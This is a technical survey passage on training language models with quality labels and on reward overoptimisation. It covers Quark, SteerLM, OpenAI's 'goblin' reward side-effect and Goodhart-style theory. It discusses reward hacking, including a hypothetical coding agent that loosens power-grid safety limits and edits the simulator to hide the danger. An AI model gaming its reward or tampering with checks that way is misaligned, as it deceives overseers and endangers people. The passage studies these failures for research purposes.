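*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) got round this limit by repeating the process to make GPT-2 Large's text less toxic. In each round, the model wrote continuations, a toxicity classifier scored them, and the algorithm sorted everything written so far by score into five equal bins, each with its own token. The model then trained on all five bins, with a KL penalty, and wrote the next round's continuations with the token for the top, least toxic bin in its input. As better text entered the pool, the standard for the top bin rose.

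Quark reduced the chance that at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic from 52% to 3.5%, slightly below the 4.4% for PPO, the reinforcement-learning method used for InstructGPT. However, the same classifier had supplied the reward and measured the result. Human raters also found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. When comparing Quark with PPO on the same kind of prompt, they preferred each in 12% of pairs.

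Lu and colleagues also tried training on the top bin alone, which amounts to discarding the rest.

| Training text | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five bins | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Top bin only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |

Discarding all but the top-scoring texts did better on the metric but worse on every other measure. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of texts that remained.

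In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch, placing a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code depending on whether its score passed a threshold. When they sampled after the "good" token, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The same classifier produced both the labels and the final scores.

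They compared this with discarding low-scored documents and repeating the rest. Discarding also greatly reduced unwanted text, and it worked best for making models follow a Python style guide. But on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Starting feedback earlier also reduced leaks of personal information. The leak score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with feedback in only the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in only the last tenth. None of this made the models safe against a determined user. Over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that produced bad text, the scores kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off.

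More recent work on larger models also favours keeping low-scored text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining surprisingly resilient to such text. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used labels to train models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A judge graded documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, and each document got one of five labels from "low" to "high". In a model trained from scratch, with labels on only part of the data, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In runs that started from a partly trained model, labels gave the same results as ordinary training with as little as 1/2.8 of the computation, including the computation used for labelling. When the researchers left the label out of the input at test time, the model did about as well as one trained without labels,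 so the gain came from being able to use a label to request high-quality text.

Labels helped less where the judge's criteria fitted the data badly or the data were already clean. Training on code with written critiques in place of labels lowered the score on one programming benchmark from 49.6 to 47.5. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to criteria designed for general prose, which don't cover whether code is correct. On curated fine-tuning data, labels added only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Labels also didn't make up for an unsuitable dataset. When a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens was trained further on a mathematics dataset, its score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 77.6 to 66.1 without labels and to 69.6 with them.

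### Several attributes at once

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) let users set several attributes of a response instead of a single quality label. They trained one model to predict seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. This model labelled a large set of conversations, and a second model learned to write responses from a prompt and a list of attribute values. They then generated responses from the second model with quality set to 9, scored them with the first model, and trained the second model again on those responses, using the first model's scores as the attribute values.

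GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 prompts relative to those of ChatGPT 3.5. Fine-tuning on the conversations without labels reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total score, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. Replacing the human labels with predicted ones added another 4.6 points, perhaps because the predicted labels followed a single standard instead of the labellers' many different ones. The final model reached 104.2%, but its answers averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Twelve human volunteers also preferred the final model to ChatGPT, with choices that implied a 59% win rate, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the judge.

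The settings varied in how well they worked. On prompts meant to provoke offensive replies, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average score on an outside classifier only from 0.063 to 0.104. The humour setting had a larger effect, but not always a useful one. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model replied "By spending it with you, of course!" at a humour setting of 9, while at low settings it gave a long list of activities.

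Supervised training on labelled text doesn't test whether a model's responses match the labels it is given. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes SteerLM 2.0, a revised method that adds a training step to address this. The model writes several responses to each request, and a reward model estimates each response's attributes. Training then moves the responses' probabilities towards those that Bayes' rule implies, given these estimates.

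Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, wrote the reward models' scores into the prompt as numbers with one decimal place. They wanted one model to serve users who weigh qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Few responses in their data scored near the top on both qualities, so after the first round of training they had the model generate more, kept those that passed a threshold on at least one score, and trained again. The whole process took about 10% of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning with several rewards.

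A rule converts the user's weights into the scores requested from the model. With two qualities, the rule sets the requested score to the maximum for any quality with a weight of at least 0.5 and scales the other down. For example, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the requested helpfulness score is the highest in the training data, and the requested harmlessness score is 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

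### Requests the data don't support

A model trained on labels from 0 to 9 has seen no examples labelled 15. If asked for a 15, it may respond as if to a stronger 9 or as if the label were noise, and the training data don't determine which. Yang and colleagues found that their model's responses scored higher when higher scores were requested, and they suggest that this trend might continue beyond the range of the training data. Their results don't depend on this extrapolation, because their own rule only requests scores within that range.

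A combination of attribute values can fall outside the training data even when each value appears in it. If nearly all the helpful answers in the data are long, a model asked for high helpfulness will also write long answers. This may partly explain why SteerLM's answers were so long. The developer can add length as a separate attribute, but the model then has only a few short and very helpful answers from which to learn that combination.

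Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, measured this problem on molecules, whose attributes software can compute exactly. They trained a small language model to write molecules as strings of text from a list of up to 25 properties. The model satisfied over 95% of the properties requested. They then defined 24 rewards, each combining one to four properties, and worked out which combination would earn the most. One reward was for making molecules more drug-like without making them more soluble in fat. When they requested the best combination directly, the results were slightly worse than the average molecule the model wrote with no request.

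Their alternative, published in April 2026, suits a user who knows how much each property matters but not which combination to request. The algorithm takes a set $S$ of property combinations from real molecules and computes the reward for each. Before every token, it runs the model once with each combination in the input and once with none. It then adjusts the log-probability of each possible next token $t$:

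$$\ln \pi_{\text{new}}(t) = \ln \pi(t) + \frac{\gamma}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} A(s)\big[\ln \pi(t\mid s) - \ln \pi(t)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

$A(s)$ is the combination's reward, centred and scaled within the set like GRPO's advantages. $\gamma$ sets the strength, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tokens that are more likely under high-reward combinations gain probability.

Suppose there are two combinations, a good one with $A = +1$ and a bad one with $A = -1$, and $\gamma = 2$. A token has a probability of 0.2 with no request, 0.4 under the good combination and 0.1 under the bad one. The adjustment is $\ln 2 + \ln 2$, which multiplies 0.2 by 4 to give 0.8. If there is only one other possible token, the same calculation reduces its value from 0.8 to 0.53. Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives the first token a probability of 0.6. This method is a form of guided decoding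 that uses the conditioned model instead of a separate scorer.

In the results, 0 is the average reward with no request and 1 is the reward of the best combination.

| Method | Mean over 24 rewards | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting the best combination | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Guidance with 8 combinations | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 combinations | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
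| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A direct request usually works best if the developer knows what to request. It did worse than guidance or reinforcement learning on four rewards, each of which set two properties that normally rise together against each other. On the drug-likeness example, the direct request scored −0.14, while guidance with 64 combinations and the longer reinforcement-learning run both scored 0.59. Guidance needs no retraining when the reward changes, but using 64 combinations requires running the model 65 times for every token.

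Reinforcement learning was the only method that went far beyond the data. On one reward it scored 2.84, compared with 0.70 for the direct request, by making valid molecules unlike any in the training set. Peysakhovich and Berman are unsure whether this was gaming or real optimisation. They chose molecules because the attributes in standard chatbot data are mostly independent or, like toxicity, rare. Their results therefore don't show how much guidance would help with trade-offs such as brevity against detail.

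### A separate channel for the label

A label in the prompt is text, so other text can outweigh it. If ten rude messages follow the label "polite", the model has conflicting clues about what comes next. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) instead feeds the labels to an encoder, a part of the network that reads nothing else. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.

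The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes another model's internal activity into features that each ideally correspond to one topic or style. The researchers started with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 4B and kept the 16,261 that were clear and neither too rare nor too common. They then grouped and selected among these to get 844 labels. They divided the training text into short segments and, for each segment, gave the encoder some labels that applied and some that didn't.

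A model learns to use a label only if the label improves its predictions beyond what the preceding text allows. The researchers therefore spliced together segments from different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next. They also trained the model to predict the next segment's labels, so that it can write without steering. A user can steer the model by describing the desired style or topic in a sentence, which a small trained component converts into label settings.

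The main model, MANCELLE-3B, trained on 54 billion tokens of text, repeated to make about 500 billion. A judge rated how strongly responses expressed a requested concept. MANCELLE-3B scored about as well as two prompted open models of similar size that had trained on more than 20 times as many tokens, although those models wrote better responses overall. When the researchers added text designed to cancel the steering, MANCELLE-3B kept most of the effect, while the prompted models lost most of it. A smaller version also beat a conventional model with the same training data and nearly the same number of parameters, which suggests that the improvement came from the design.

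Putting the request in the prompt can steer a model more strongly than using the separate channel. After fine-tuning on examples of steered conversations with the request in the prompt, Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, expressed the concepts more strongly than MANCELLE-3B, as long as nobody tried to cancel the request. Interventions on MANCELLE-3B's internal activity weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other methods. MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 38.6% for a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a gap that Castillo and colleagues attribute to the repeated data. Labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, but without the repetition it would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining run itself.

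### OpenAI's goblins

Commercial chatbots usually take style as an instruction in the system prompt. ChatGPT offered several personalities this way. One, "Nerdy", used a prompt instructing the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for fitting that description. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) traces how the reward also changed its models' writing under other prompts.

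After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increases didn't seem alarming. With GPT-5.4, mentions of these creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found them concentrated in the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

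OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This was unintended: the reward was a proxy for playfulness, and a goblin metaphor was an easy way to score well on it.

That explained the goblin mentions in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, since the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions without the prompt started at a much lower rate but grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

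OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which playful responses earn a higher reward, and some of those responses contain a distinctive word. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's outputs. Developers then use some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also mentioned frogs, but most of those uses turned out to be legitimate.

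OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training texts that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions, but the model's underlying tendency remained. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions back.

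The evidence for the spread is observational, since OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. But the parallel growth in the two conditions is hard to explain otherwise, and the mechanism is plausible, because rewarding outputs under some prompts changed parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Conditional training at least gives the model contrasting examples under each label, whereas a reward that applies under only one prompt gives it no example of what to avoid under the others.

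A developer who trains a style for one setting therefore can't assume that it will stay there, and needs to measure its side effects both with and without the prompt that calls for it. The developer also needs to keep outputs from that setting out of the general fine-tuning data, or at least label them, because a goblin metaphor copied without its Nerdy prompt trains the model to answer any user that way.

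## Deciding how hard to optimise

Each optimisation method has a setting for how hard it optimises, such as the number of draws, the weight of the KL penalty or the number of training steps. To see what optimising harder can gain, suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 100 draws from such a distribution is on average 2.51 above the mean, so a developer who could see quality directly would gain 2.51 by keeping the best response. But the developer sees only the score, which has a standard deviation of √2, so the top score is on average 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that. The selected response is therefore on average 1.77 better than the mean, which is 71% of the possible gain and half as far above the mean as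 its score. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the gain would be 1.25.

More draws always help in this model, but only because very large normal errors are rare. Suppose instead that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. Its variance is smaller (0.75), but it exceeds 10 once in a thousand responses, which a normal error practically never does.

| Responses drawn | Gain if quality were visible | Gain with normal error | Gain with heavy-tailed error |
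|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

With 10,000 draws, the largest error is typically around 20, while quality rarely exceeds 4. The response with the largest error is nearly always selected, and its quality is close to that of a response picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of responses above a score threshold returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, expected quality keeps rising as long as better responses exist.

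They also prove that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. With the heavy-tailed error above, one response in a billion has an error over 1,000. Errors above that level average 1,500, so a policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. If one in 100,000 of its responses instead has an error over a million, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Quality barely changes in either case, but a developer who watched only the score and the divergence would see a large improvement from a tiny change.

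The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, didn't seem to have this fault. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a rubric's, can't have a heavy tail. However, the theory's reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes related errors on all of them.

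### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens with real reward models in a synthetic experiment, where they trained smaller proxies on a gold model's labels. Each proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, always labelled in favour of the response with the higher gold score. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

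They express the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. With the base policy's average gold score set to 0, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall.

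Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score.

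The formulas also give the cost of missing the peak, whatever the constants are.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak's | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | Worse than the base policy | 0% |

Stopping too early therefore loses much less output quality than stopping too late by the same factor. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should err towards a smaller budget.

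Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at the start, which can't be right. They kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

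Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the proxy score by the same amount, so a KL budget measured for one method doesn't carry over to the other. KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

In one example, the prompt was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one, "A sponge". The curves show how far a proxy drifts from the gold model that labelled its training data, and human ratings might have started to fall sooner.

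### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven penalty weights. The gold score was the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

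As divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods, although IPO was less prone to the decline. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. With weak penalties, the models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, so a developer who trains for a full pass may get a worse model than one who stops early.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as $d$ increases, but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

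Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training statistics could show when to stop. For a model of a given size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was clearly related to the win rate. Penalising length didn't remove the hump in the win rate. A developer who uses DPO needs an outside measure of quality during training as much as one who uses reinforcement learning.

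### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

Optimising harder is wasteful or harmful if there is too little data. Collecting more data helps only if the optimisation budget is large enough to use it.

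Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. A base policy that knows nothing about the rewards picks among the suitable responses, and an informed policy can also use the comparisons. The informed policy's gain $\Delta$ satisfies

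$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two parts. The first limits the gain from a small change in the policy. A general inequality for KL divergence, applied to normal rewards, gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises the right-hand side and gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-64, which has a divergence of 3.17 nats, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations. Selecting directly on quality would gain 2.3, so the limit is fairly tight.

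The second part limits what can be learned from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data provide no information about any other response, so the expected quality of those is only average. Even if the comparisons identified the best of the $2pM$ responses, the gain couldn't exceed the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$. More data helps slowly because each new response adds only one draw, and the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of draws.

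Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit. Their method takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair, and picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. Since $\ln\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\ln M$, the guaranteed gain for large budgets is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit. The guaranteed gain grows at the same rate when labellers make random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model, though the guarantee is weaker when the errors are large.

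To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model. It labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, all written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain each proxy reached at any number of draws. They fitted four formulas, each with a free slope and intercept, to these peaks.

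| Proxy, labels | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The figures are $R^2$, the share of the variation that each formula explains. With exact labels, the predicted formula had an $R^2$ of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted the responses to imitate KL-penalised training instead of picking the best one. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones, but the predicted formula still explained about 95% of the variation.

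These fits leave little doubt that returns to data diminish sharply, but they don't establish that the returns follow a square root. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fits equally well, and the free intercept makes both formulas more flexible. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by 11% ($\sqrt{12.6/10.3} \approx 1.11$). A tenfold increase adds 17% starting from 600 comparisons and 9% starting from 300,000. At $2 to $5 per human comparison, going from 30,000 to 300,000 would cost between $540,000 and $1.35 million. Doubling the gain achieved with 30,000 comparisons would take about $8 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons. The percentages are somewhat higher if the data overlap little with the prompts. With $p$ at 0.01, for example, going from 30,000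 to 300,000 adds 18%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows as $\ln(pM)$. Under this rule, ten times as much data justifies a budget 2.3 nats larger, which for best-of-n means ten times as many draws. But developers can't use the rule to set their initial budget, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset.

The theory also treats each response as a separate item and assumes nothing else is known about it. In the experiment, none of the test prompts appeared in training, so the gains came from the proxies' ability to generalise. The constant $p$ represents that ability only crudely. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score is a model's output, and a larger gold model may make some of the same errors as the proxies that use its labels. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

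### What theory rules out

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by finding an incomplete proxy that training could raise without ever lowering quality. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and hackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because a set of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy never has a lower true value.

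This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the others, averaging 1.2 points on both the proxy and the true reward. A second robot cleans the attic and kitchen every day, averaging 1 point on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second earns more true reward.

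Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a policy can shift its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. If two such sums both vary across policies but rank them differently, some small shift in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. A language model is a probability distribution that training adjusts in small steps, so any realistic proxy for its quality is hackable in this sense.

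However, Skalse and colleagues also proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem to require that the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie on a single line. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only needs to choose among ten finished models, but the developer's own proxy may still rank them wrongly, because the theorem guarantees only that some useful unhackable proxy exists.

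Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their test for hackability is very strict. A proxy fails if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, that happens only when the divergence is more than four times the value at which true reward peaks. The looser definition suits a developer who wants to avoid disasters, but a policy can lose most of its gains in true reward without counting as hacking.

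Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe when the optimiser is extremely capable. In their model, an agent knows its environment fully and picks whatever policy leads to the outcomes its proxy scores highest. They define a catastrophe relative to an uninformed policy, which achieves little but also does little harm. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, set no higher than that policy's value. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

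$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

units of information about the true reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ here compares two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$, where $v$ is roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary objective. The constant $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this is most likely.

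Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion. The divergence is 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, about 90 times as many as Liu and colleagues used for their reward models.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Knowing the value of one outcome must give no information about the value of any other, and which outcomes the agent can reach must be unrelated to which are good. The objective must depend only on outcomes, and the developer must fix it before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that clustering needn't reduce the requirement much if similar outcomes tend to be unreachable together.

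The first assumption describes chatbot replies poorly. If a reply is good, a slightly reworded version is usually good too, which is why reward models work at all on new prompts. The theory is more relevant to agents that act over long periods, where an unfamiliar strategy may lead to results unlike anything in the data. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages a power grid. To reduce recorded outages, it loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

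A theorem shows that, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy with that much information does better than an uninformed policy when optimised by some limited amount, provided the available uninformed policies differ in value. The theorem doesn't give the right amount of optimisation, so the developer has to find it by measurement.

### Setting the budget

The most reliable method is to save copies of the policy during training, get gold scores for each and plot them against $d$. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so copies saved at regular intervals are about evenly spaced in $d$. If two neighbouring copies have similar gold scores, the earlier one is the safer choice because the curves can fall quickly. Any change of reward model or training method requires a new measurement.

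A KL penalty can hold the policy near the chosen budget, but the evidence conflicts on whether it does anything more. In Gao and colleagues' runs, policies trained with and without the penalty had equal gold scores at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but requires more training steps.

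The penalty can also work better when its reference policy is updated during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes periodically replacing the base policy in the penalty with the current policy. This worked better than both a fixed penalty and one that weakened over time. The proposed explanation is that the new reference keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has proved accurate. A developer who does this should still record the divergence from the original model, because the penalty no longer limits it.

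Automatic stopping rules can save computation by abandoning unpromising runs, and *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two. One stops a run if the KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row. The other stops it if the training reward keeps falling sharply or stays at zero. These rules catch unstable runs, but a policy can overoptimise smoothly, with a steadily rising reward, and trigger neither.

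A second reward model gives a better warning of over-optimisation. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against the first model and used the second only to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check needs no new labels, but both models learn from the same labellers, so both tend to miss the faults that those labellers consistently miss. The developer has good reason to stop optimising if the second model's score stalls, but even if it keeps rising, people still need to read a sample of the responses.

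The developer can also move the peak by collecting fresh comparisons between responses from the current policy and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues work out the benefit if each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the total distance $d$ and the constants stay the same:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

The peak then occurs at $k$ times the distance, with $k$ times the gain. This scaling is unlikely to hold over many rounds, since it implies that ten rounds would give ten times the improvement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found in simulations that overoptimisation shrank with each round, but improvements began to level off after about three. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

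Even so, new comparisons are a better use of a labelling budget than the theory of diminishing returns suggests. Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses every pair before learning anything about quality, and Marklund and colleagues assume that the objective never changes. Neither assumption holds when a developer labels what the policy has just started to write. If the policy has begun to describe tornadoes when asked about sponges, a few hundred labels on those answers could improve the reward model more than many thousands on answers it already ranks correctly.

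## Training on users' reactions in a live product

Collecting new labels whenever a policy's outputs change is slow and expensive, but users of a live product provide similar feedback for free. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can see which suggestions users accept.

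These reactions also come from people doing their own work, so training on them avoids the errors of a simulated user. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly in simulated sessions, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) says that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### What a reaction measures

Most users don't say what they think of a response. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82% of users' next messages gave no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. In some of the negative messages, users complained about correct refusals.

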